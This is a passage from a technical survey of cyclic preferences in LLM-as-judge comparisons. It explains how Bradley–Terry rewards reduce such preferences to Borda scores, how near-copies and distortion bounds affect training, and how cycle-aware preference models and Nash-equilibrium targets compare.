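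The lack of cycles between models does not rule out cycles in training, because training rewards a policy by comparing responses to the same prompt. If a judge prefers model A to B, B to C and C to A on half the prompts, and has the opposite preferences on the rest, the average may show three ties even though no model beats both others on any prompt.

### Recent judges

More recent measurements that exclude ties also find few cycles. Liu and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one good response and three worse ones for each prompt. The cycle incidence rate was between 5% and 9% across the leading models they tested, including 5.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The judges declared a tie on about 8% of pairs. If those ties fall at random, a judge that flipped a coin on the remaining pairs would have a rate of about 53%, compared with 62.5% without ties. The rates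 for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 correspond to cycles in roughly 1% to 4% of triples.

The prompt affects the rate as much as the model does. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the rate varied from 2.3% to 6.7% across four prompts. It was 5.7% with a prompt to find a winner wherever possible, and 2.3% with an almost identical prompt to declare a tie if in doubt. This measure leaves out tied comparisons, so a judge that declares more ties looks more consistent, though it can look less consistent on measures that count conflicts with ties.

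The rates are also lower than they would be if the judge's mistakes were mostly random. With the prompt that gave a rate of 6.7%, Qwen3-32B chose the good response over a worse one 85.7% of the time. If the other 14.3% were independent errors, equally likely on every pair, about 12% of triples would be cyclic and at least 24% of groups of four would contain a cycle. Most of the mistakes are therefore probably consistent with some ranking, as when a judge ranks a polished but wrong answer above all the others. By the same calculation, a judge with 10% independent errors would produce a cycle in at least 18% of groups of four, so real judges appear less noisy than the simulated ones in *Voting with the Graph*.

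Larger groups of outputs are much more likely to contain a cycle than single triples are. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models compared eight systems' summaries of 30 documents, with three queries per pair. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a 0.8% rate averages about 0.45 cyclic triples per document.

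The cycles were spread unevenly across documents. On one document, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples were cyclic, which is more than the 14 expected from random choices and close to the maximum of 20. Its coefficient of consistency on that document was 0.15. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini each had no cycles on at least half the documents. An average over prompts can therefore hide a few prompts on which the judge has no usable ranking.

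Training often compares more than four responses at a time. A group of 16 has 560 triples, so if 1% to 4% of triples are cyclic, it will contain about 6 to 22 cyclic triples on average. Many of these may share the same pair of responses, since a single reversed verdict can create several cycles.

### Samples from one policy

Most of these studies compared responses from different models or writers, and RewardBench 2 deliberately includes a response that is better than the rest. In training, the responses usually come from one policy answering the same prompt, so they tend to be closer in quality. Judges are probably more likely to produce cycles on such responses, because GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the models were close. Gupta and Kumar's results also support this. Llama-3.1-70B produced a cycle on 67% of documents when judging fluency, on which the summaries hardly differed,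 and on 33% when judging coherence.

Zhang and colleagues measured this case directly when they compared joint and item-by-item checklist judging. They sampled the responses to each prompt from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used Qwen3-14B as the judge. With enough responses per prompt, cycles were frequent under both methods, although item-by-item judging produced fewer.

The two methods' rates are measured slightly differently. For item-by-item judging, Zhang and colleagues computed a rate for each checklist item and averaged the results. A prompt can have a low average and still be cyclic on one of its items. For example, if each of five items had an independent 10% chance of a cycle, 41% of prompts would have a cycle on at least one item. The judge also scored each comparison on a five-point scale, which allows ties. If the two best responses tie, there is no Condorcet winner,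 even without a cycle.

Human raters also find some of these comparisons hard, but evidence on how often their preferences cycle is less direct, partly because many datasets cannot reveal cycles. AlpacaEval's human labels, for example, cover two responses per question, and a cycle needs at least three. The conference version of *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgments on the pairs its filter discarded as sources of intransitivity with those on the pairs it kept. Annotators agreed with each other on 34.4% of the discarded pairs and 52.6% of the kept pairs. The model's verdicts matched theirs on 51.2% and 80.6%, respectively. These results fit the view that intransitivity is concentrated on close or ambiguous pairs, but they do not show that the annotators' own preferences were cyclic.

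Brocai and Becker argue that close pairs make judges look worse than they are, because mistakes on them barely affect a ranking of texts that vary widely in quality. In their experiments, a judge's consistency on pairs that were far apart had a correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched the human one. For the overall rate of intransitivity, the correlation was −0.61, which was not statistically significant with only 12 data points.

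That argument is convincing for grading essays, but it applies less well to training, where a group of samples may contain few pairs that are far apart. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when judges have to distinguish between models of similar ability.

Cycles among close responses may also do less harm. If each response beats the next with probability 0.51, a policy that always gives the same response loses to its worst rival 51% of the time. In the example with probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, a policy that always answers B loses to A 65% of the time. The cycle rates above don't distinguish weak cycles from strong ones, so a judge with many weak cycles could do less harm than one with a few strong ones, unless the training objective amplifies small preferences.

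## What a Bradley–Terry reward does with a cyclic judge

No scalar reward can reproduce a preference cycle, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a cyclic judge still produces a scalar reward. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score, their average win rate against the others. Training then moves the policy towards the response with the highest score, even if another response beats it head to head.

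### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose developers compare every pair of responses equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. With unlimited data, the fit minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

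The right side is the expected number of wins for $y$ if it is compared once with every other response. The left side is the number the fitted model predicts. The fit therefore matches each response's total but may get individual pairs wrong.

The ranking follows from adding one half to both sides, for the comparison of $y$ with itself. The left side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same increasing function for every response, so a response with more total wins must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for comparisons that pool different people or criteria without recording which person or criterion produced each one. They add a small penalty on large rewards so that the minimum always exists. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on total wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst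 Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

In the example with $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$, A has a Borda score of 0.55, and B and C have 0.475 each. B and C have equal scores, so they must have the same reward, which can be set to zero. In the fitted Bradley–Terry model, A must then beat each of them with probability 0.55, so its reward is $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$.

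| | Judge | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| **B over C** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **C over A** | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The fit predicts that A beats C 55% of the time, but the judge prefers C 55% of the time. The fit underestimates all three links of the cycle by 0.10. These errors cancel in each response's total because each response wins one link and loses another. A judge with probabilities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 for the three links would have no cycle but would produce exactly the same rewards.

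### Where training leads

Without a KL penalty, the best policy under these rewards always answers A, and a policy that always answers C beats it 55% of the time. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, training multiplies A's probability relative to B's and C's by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often, the trained policy with $\beta = 1$ answers A 38% of the time and B and C 31% each. With $\beta = 0.1$, it answers A 79% of the time, and always answering C beats it 53% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum in the idealized setting of *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025).

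A comes first because it beats B by more than it loses to C. If all three links had probability 0.60, the three responses would have equal Borda scores and equal rewards, and the data would favour none of them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) points out that randomness in training would still probably give one response a slightly higher reward, and the policy would move towards it.

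This kind of instability does not require a cycle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when two responses are almost tied, a tiny change in support can flip the unpenalized policy from one to the other.

### Copies of a response can change the winner

Suppose the pool of rivals contains several copies of C, perhaps the same answer in slightly different words, and the judge is indifferent between the copies. The Borda scores are then as follows.

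| Copies of C | A | B | Each copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.488 |

B benefits because it beats C, and A suffers because it loses to C. With three copies, the fitted rewards are about 0.16 for B, 0.04 for A and 0 for C. An unpenalized policy now always answers B, which loses to A 65% of the time. The new policy therefore loses to its strongest rival more often than the old policy lost to its own.

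Near-copies are hard to avoid when a language model writes the responses, because its samples tend to repeat a few answers in different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a fitting method robust if, when a near-copy is added, the existing rewards barely change and the copy gets nearly the same reward as the original. They prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense.

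To limit the effect of copies, Halpern and colleagues weight each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. If A, B and C each account for a third of that space, three copies of C get a ninth each, and A comes first again. In a case study with answers to a single prompt and language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one. The method needs a measure of distance between responses, and they note that its guarantee depends on how good that measure is.

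How developers pick pairs also matters. If they draw both responses independently from the same distribution, the derivation above still works, with rivals weighted by how often they appear. If some pairings are more common than independent draws would make them, each response has its own mix of rivals. A response compared mostly with weak rivals can then win more often than one compared mostly with strong rivals without getting a higher reward, so the average win rate no longer determines the ranking.

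The reward also depends on how comparisons are labeled. Developers often replace the probabilities with a majority verdict for each pair. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the fit then ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule). In the example, each response wins one contest, so all three rewards are equal and a KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a related result that reward learning does select a Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one verdict per pair, a response that beats all the others also has the highest possible Borda score. But the response that wins on single verdicts may not win among users at large.

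### Passing over the majority's choice

A Bradley–Terry reward can also put the wrong response first when the judge's preferences have no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

Three out of five people rank blue first, so blue beats both red and green by 60% to 40%. But all five prefer red to green. If each person gives a colour one point for every colour they rank below it, red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, which implies that red beats blue 58% of the time.

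Without green, blue would have a higher reward than red. Adding green reverses the order, although all five people prefer red to green and none has changed their mind about red and blue.

### Win rate against one fixed opponent

Developers can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on its win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. This uses the judge's actual probabilities, but each response still has a single score because the opponent is fixed. Zhang and Ranganath note that different opponents generally lead to different optimal policies. In the example, each pure opponent has a different best reply.

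| Fixed opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | C |
| **B** | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| **C** | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |

If developers train a policy to convergence against A, then repeatedly train a new policy against the latest one, the policy cycles from A to C to B and back to A. Each new policy beats its predecessor at least 55% of the time, so a developer who only compares successive versions would think the policy was steadily improving.

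Refitting a Bradley–Terry reward on fresh samples can start the same loop. Suppose a policy answers A with probability $p$ and splits the rest equally between B and C. Against samples from this policy, A's win rate is $0.5p + 0.55(1-p)$ and C's is $0.55p + 0.45(1-p)$. C's win rate is higher than A's when $p$ exceeds two thirds. The policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ answers A 79% of the time, so a reward fitted to that policy's samples would rank C first.

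### The case for Borda

Losing to C may not make A a bad answer. A beats B by more than it loses to C, and Borda takes these margins into account, whereas a count of wins does not. Borda also tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note that it ranks polarizing responses lower, which suits a product with many kinds of users. The usual objection is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest that this may be one reason models can come across as "the safe average".

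A stronger defence would be that the Borda score tracks how much users value each response on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking responses by Borda score and by average utility gives the same order if individual tastes add the same kind of independent random variation to every response. Otherwise the orders can differ, because the Borda score converts each person's utility for a response into a percentile among all the responses and then averages the percentiles. A very large benefit to a few people may therefore raise a response's score only slightly. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns not to mention a grant for low-income students, because most of the users who give feedback have high incomes and prefer other content.

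They tested this on simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, all users value a response at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the users value it at twice its number and half at zero. The average value still equals the number, so response 0.95 is better on average than response 0.79. But response 0.95 has a Borda score of only about 0.53, while response 0.79 has a score of 0.89. The reward model they trained closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values.

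The colour example shows why comparisons alone may not determine which response is best on average. Suppose the two people who prefer red value it at 1 and blue at 0, while the other three value blue at 1 and red at 0.9. Red then has an average value of 0.94 and blue 0.60, so Borda's choice of red is correct. If the three instead value red at 0.1, its average falls to 0.46 and blue is better. If people always choose the colour they value more, the comparisons are identical in both cases.

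### How much average utility can be lost

People do not always choose the option they value more, but how consistently they choose it gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user assigns every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y) - u(z)))$. The larger $\eta$ is, the more reliably choices follow utilities. Users may have completely different utilities, so their pooled preferences can be cyclic. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio, over all populations of users, between the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach and the average utility of the policy the method produces.

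The central quantity is

$$D = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

If a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ about 2.34. When each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D$ for every number of responses. The Nash policy, the mixture that no rival beats more than half the time, achieves $D$. Without a KL penalty, a Bradley–Terry reward has a distortion above $D$ but at most $D^2$, about 5.5 here. For large $\eta$, its distortion is at least about $\eta$, twice that of the Nash policy.

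The limit on all methods comes from populations in which every pair of responses ties at 50%. Suppose a small minority values one special response at 1 and the others at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and the others at some tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every pair ties, so no method can tell from the data which response is special. Yet its average utility is $D$ times that of the others. The sigmoid flattens out at large utility differences, so the minority's strong preference moves the win rate less than in proportion to its strength.

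The bound for Borda uses the same curvature twice. Let $U(y)$ be the average utility of $y$, $L = 1/4$ the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12)/\eta$ its average slope between 0 and $\eta$, so that $D = L/\ell$. For every pair,

$$\eta\big(\ell\, U(y) - L\, U(z)\big) \le P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \le \eta\big(L\, U(y) - \ell\, U(z)\big).$$

Let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest Borda score, $y^*$ the one with the highest average utility, and $\bar U$ the average utility of the comparison pool.

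1. Since $\hat y$ scores at least as high as $y^*$, averaging the inequalities over the pool gives $L\,U(\hat y) + (L - \ell)\,\bar U \ge \ell\, U(y^*)$.
2. Since the highest Borda score is at least one half, $\bar U \le (L/\ell)\, U(\hat y)$.
3. Substituting the second into the first gives $U(y^*) \le (L/\ell)^2\, U(\hat y) = D^2\, U(\hat y)$.

The Nash policy avoids the second step because, when compared directly, it does at least as well as any other allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility.

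A limit on how far the policy can move from the reference makes the scalar reward's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, here called X, Y and Z. With $\eta = 4.6$, the utilities could be as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **96% of users** | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| **4% of users** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

X beats Y about 70% of the time, but against Z, X wins 4.6% of the time and Y 4.9%, thanks to the minority. If Z is in nearly all the comparisons, Y gets a higher reward than X. This is harmless if the policy can move to Z. But if the reference policy almost never writes Z, the limit keeps Z rare, and training shifts probability from X to Y, although users value X about five times as much as Y on average. As $\eta$ grows, the worst-case ratio grows exponentially, while the Nash policy's distortion stays within $D$. If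 developers pair responses in a correlated way, the scalar reward's distortion has no upper bound for a given $\eta$.

These results also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, fits the same Bradley–Terry model and tends to sample new and highly ranked models more often. The assumption of one comparison per user also roughly holds. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), 90,000 users cast the 240,000 votes in the January 2024 dataset, fewer than three each on average.

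Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees, then measured the average ratings directly. The Nash policy's mean distortion was only 1.28, even in the group it served worst.

The exponential loss for scalar rewards also depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, where Z dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the policy. Developers often remove this mismatch by collecting comparisons between the reference policy's own samples. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case, beyond the lower bound of roughly $\eta$ that already holds without a KL penalty.

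## Preference models that can represent cycles

A Bradley–Terry reward matches how often each response wins overall, but it can get individual pairs wrong. Developers can avoid this by fitting a model that scores pairs instead of single responses. The benefit depends on how much of the judge's behaviour a ranking fails to capture, which developers can measure.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking part and a cyclic part

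Let the margin $m(y, z) = P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12$ be the judge's preference for $y$ over $z$ relative to a tie. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any table of margins splits into two parts:

$$m(y, z) = \underbrace{f(y) - f(z)}_{\text{ranking part}} + \underbrace{c(y, z)}_{\text{cyclic part}}, \qquad f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[m(y, z)\big].$$

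The score $f(y)$ is the average margin of $y over the pool of responses, including itself, so it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda score. The cyclic part averages to zero for every response, so in that part, a response's gains against some responses cancel its losses against others.

In the example with $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$, A has a margin of 0.15 against B, −0.05 against C and 0 against itself, so $f(A) = 0.10/3 \approx 0.033$. B and C both score about −0.017.

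| | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **B over C** | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| **C over A** | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

The ranking part gives A a lead of 0.05 over both B and C, as the Bradley–Terry fit did. The remainder is a constant 0.10 around the loop. The judge's preferences form a cycle because 0.10 is more than the 0.05 by which C trails A in the ranking.

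Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, get the same split by least squares, a method now known as HodgeRank. They find the scores whose differences are closest to the observed margins, and the residual is the cyclic part. The method also works when some pairs are missing.

### What the cyclic share means

The squares of the ranking part and the cyclic part add up to the squares of the margins. In the example, the ranking part contributes 0.005 and the cyclic part 0.030, so the cyclic share is 86%. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the residual as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, because the larger it is, the less accurately any scalar reward can describe the judge.

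A large cyclic share can occur without a cycle. With three responses, a share below one third rules out a cycle, a share above two thirds guarantees one, and anything in between is compatible with either. The share also rises with the number of responses. If a judge gives one verdict per pair and follows a ranking perfectly, the cyclic share is $(n-2)/(3n)$ for $n$ responses, because a win over a close rival counts as much as a win over the worst response. A judge that picks winners at random averages $(n-2)/n$. For eight responses these figures are 25% and 75%, so a practitioner who measures 40% should compare it with both before attributing it to cycles. Repeating the comparisons also helps, because random error adds to the cyclic part.

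Jiang and colleagues also distinguish inconsistencies within triples from longer loops. They suggest that if most of the residual comes from triples, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be unreliable while the order of the 4th and 60th is sound. A longer loop can occur without an inconsistent triple only when some pairs were never compared. For example, if a developer compares only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there is no set of three items in which every pair was compared.

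### Reading both responses together

The most direct way to represent cycles is a network that takes the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs a preference probability. Its outputs need not fit a ranking. But $K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a group of 16 needs 120 evaluations, or 240 if the network reads each pair in both orders. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that shuffling the order during training reduces position effects but leaves the output highly asymmetric.

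### One vector per response

Their alternative, the General Preference Model (GPM), reads each response once and gives it a vector. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $z$ are

$$s(y, z) = v_1(y)\,v_2(z) - v_2(y)\,v_1(z).$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, so the two preference probabilities always sum to one. If every vector has length one and $\theta$ is its angle, the formula becomes $s(y, z) = \sin(\theta_z - \theta_y)$. A response then beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock–paper–scissors. Each response is 120° behind the one it beats, so it wins with log-odds of $\sin 120° \approx 0.87$, or a probability of 70%.

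Vectors of different lengths can reproduce the uneven cycle in the running example. If A is (1, 0), B is (0, 0.62) and C is (−0.65, −0.20), the log-odds around the loop are 0.62, 0.40 and 0.20, which give probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55.

Larger models add up the scores from several two-dimensional blocks. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough blocks can represent any table of preferences, though the number needed depends on the table. A long loop fits in two dimensions if each response also beats several others further along. But Balduzzi and colleagues show that a loop of eight responses needs six dimensions if each response beats only the next and ties with the rest. Zhang and colleagues used two to eight dimensions, fixed the vectors' length at one, and added a gate that weights each block according to the prompt.

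A group of 16 responses needs only 16 passes through the network, since the products between vectors take almost no compute. But the network must summarize each response separately, so it cannot check one response's details against another's.

### When one response beats a whole cycle

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the vector model. If each response $y$ has the vector $(r(y), 1)$, the score for $y$ against $z$ is $r(y) - r(z)$. But a model with few dimensions may not be able to represent a ranking and a cycle at the same time.

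*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) studies a response D that beats every member of a cycle, and proves that two-dimensional vectors cannot represent this. In two dimensions, the vectors of the cycle's members surround the origin, so some weighted average of them is zero. D's score is linear in its opponent's vector, so the same weighted average of D's scores against them is zero, and the scores cannot all be positive. Four dimensions can be enough, with one two-dimensional block for the cycle and another for D's lead.

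Their theorem also states that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle that the model cannot represent together with a dominant response D, one that beats every response in the cycle. The proof shows only that no vector for D works when the cycle's vectors are fixed in advance, with the same circle in every block. In four or more dimensions, the model could instead put that circle in one block and use another block for D, as the paper's own construction does.

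The limit applies if the model must match exact probabilities. Suppose five responses stand in a circle and each beats the next two with probability 0.7. Reproducing these probabilities takes four dimensions, and an even mixture of the five responses ties with each of them. Their vectors therefore average to zero in any four-dimensional representation, so the model cannot represent a sixth response that beats all five.

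To make room for a dominant response, Huang and colleagues add a scalar output to the vector model. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model has the score

$$s(y, z) = r(y) - r(z) + v(y)^\top W v(z),$$

where $W$ is antisymmetric. The vector term is bounded, so a large enough $r(D)$ beats any cycle. In practice they also limit $r$ to a fixed range, and the guarantee holds only if that range is wide enough.

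The two terms match the ranking and cyclic parts of the decomposition only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, the vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The vector term therefore also contained part of the ranking, so its size does not measure how cyclic the judge is.

### Results on cycles and on benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They switched criteria from pair to pair, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. The vector model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four test sets, and the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so three of the Bradley–Terry model's four results, at about 62%, are close to the best possible,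 although Zhang and colleagues compare its results to random guessing. The test comparisons came from the training dataset, so the results show what the models can represent, not whether they can predict new cycles.

Huang and colleagues added a dominant response to such cycles. The two-dimensional vector model failed to learn the cycles, as the theorem implies. The hybrid model was faster than a four-dimensional vector model at learning to pick out the dominant response, and it reached higher final accuracy.

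The differences are much smaller on ordinary benchmarks. The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent at its best number of dimensions. Both teams trained on versions of the same collection of about 80,000 comparisons.

| Benchmark and base model | Trained by | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
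| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The vector model's largest lead, 7.4 points, fell to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues retrained both models, mainly because the Bradley–Terry baseline improved by five points. They used the same temperature for every model, which may have helped the baseline.

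These gains can't come from predicting cycles, because the test data contains none. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a chosen response with a rejected one, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), outside its Ties category, tests only whether the model picks the correct response, so a scalar reward could score 100% on both.

The hybrid model's lead on RewardBench 2 could also be due to chance. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,763 cases outside Ties. The average weights the six categories equally, so each case in a small category counts more. Each average has a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.3 points, although the estimated differences between models are somewhat more precise because the models were tested on the same prompts. Huang and colleagues single out Ties as evidence that the hybrid handles complex preferences. The reported Ties scores all correspond to whole numbers out of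 102, and with Llama-3.1-8B the hybrid leads by one item.

Small design changes affect the average about as much as the scalar output does. For the larger hybrid on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the fixed vector length raised the average from 70.67 to 71.25, and removing the prompt-dependent gate raised it to 71.04. Neither team reports a scalar model with a comparable gate and as many extra parameters, which would be needed to separate the effect of representing cycles from that of added capacity.

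### Results after training a policy

A preference model that scores better on benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B with SPPO, a self-play method, and with their own variant, which replaces win rates with average log-odds. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language-model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. The vector model gave a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons. In 10 of them, however, it gave a lower length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. In one case, the raw rate rose from 38.6% to 41.5% while the average answer grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vector model may value comprehensive answers more, but a stronger length bias would explain the results equally well.

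Huang and colleagues combined their hybrid model with Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), which changes the weight of the two terms during training. In round $t$ the score is

$$s_t = \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_{\text{scalar}} + \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_{\text{vector}}.$$

This weighting is meant to teach the policy general quality before finer, possibly cyclic, preferences. As $t$ grows, both weights approach one, and Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy then approaches the Nash policy of the full preference model. But their experiments had only three rounds. With the default $\lambda = 1$, the scalar term's weights were 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the vector term's were 0, 0.29 and 0.42.

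The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, for a policy that started at 33.1%. The columns show which base model supplied the preferences.

| Preference model and training method | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.3 | 41.1 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.0 | 40.6 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.8 | 41.9 |

With the smaller preference model, the full method beat Bradley–Terry by 4.7 points. Much of that lead appeared in the first round, after which DSPPO was at 40.3% and Bradley–Terry at 37.4%. In that round the vector term had no weight and the policy trained on a scalar reward alone, so the early gain did not come from optimizing against cyclic preferences. The hybrid's scalar may be better because the vector term absorbed some inconsistencies while the preference model was training, or the doubled weight may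 have strengthened the training signal.

The results of varying $\lambda$ suggest the same conclusion. With the larger preference model, emphasizing the vector term early, at $\lambda = -1$, gave 38.7%, compared with 40.6% for constant equal weights and 41.9% for the default.

AlpacaEval measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, so it could not show the main benefit expected from modelling cycles. A more suitable test would look for the rival that does best against the trained policy and check whether that rival beats this policy less often than it beats one trained on a scalar reward.

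## The Nash policy as the target when no response wins

A preference model that can represent cycles still leaves open which policy to train toward. When every response loses to some other response, the usual target is the Nash policy, a mixture of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### A game between two policies

Suppose two policies each submit a response to the same prompt and the judge picks the winner. The first policy, $\pi$, wins with probability $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, and the second wins the rest of the time. Munos and colleagues aim for the policy with the best worst case:

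$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If the policy can answer each prompt independently, this splits into a separate game for each prompt.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the order in which the players choose their mixtures does not matter:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = \min_{\pi'} \max_\pi P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Call this common value $v$. The two players have the same options and the same judge, which fixes $v$:

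1. Since $P(\pi \succ \pi') = 1 - P(\pi' \succ \pi)$, the right side equals $1 - \max_{\pi'} \min_{\pi} P(\pi' \succ \pi)$.
2. That maximum is the left side with the names of the players swapped, so the right side is $1 - v$.
3. Therefore $v = 1 - v$, and $v = \tfrac12$.

There is always a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival. Testing a candidate against each single response is enough to check it, because its win rate against a mixture is an average of those results. When the list of responses is short, linear programming can find this policy by maximizing $v$ subject to $\sum_y \pi(y) P(y \succ z) \ge v$ for every response $z$. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so developers approach the equilibrium through self-play.

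### Solving the example

In the example with $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$, the Nash policy uses all three responses. Each response must then win exactly half the time against the mixture, because none can win more than half and the weighted average of their win rates is the mixture's win rate against itself, which is one half.

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the weights on A, B and C. A gains 0.15 against B and loses 0.05 against C, so it breaks even when $0.15b = 0.05c$. Similarly, B breaks even when $0.10c = 0.15a$, and C when $0.05a = 0.10b$. These equations give $a : b : c = 2 : 1 : 3$, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The next table checks these weights by splitting each response's win rate by the Nash policy's answer.

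| Rival always answers | Wins against A (1/3) | Wins against B (1/6) | Wins against C (1/2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.167 | 0.108 | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| **B** | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| **C** | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

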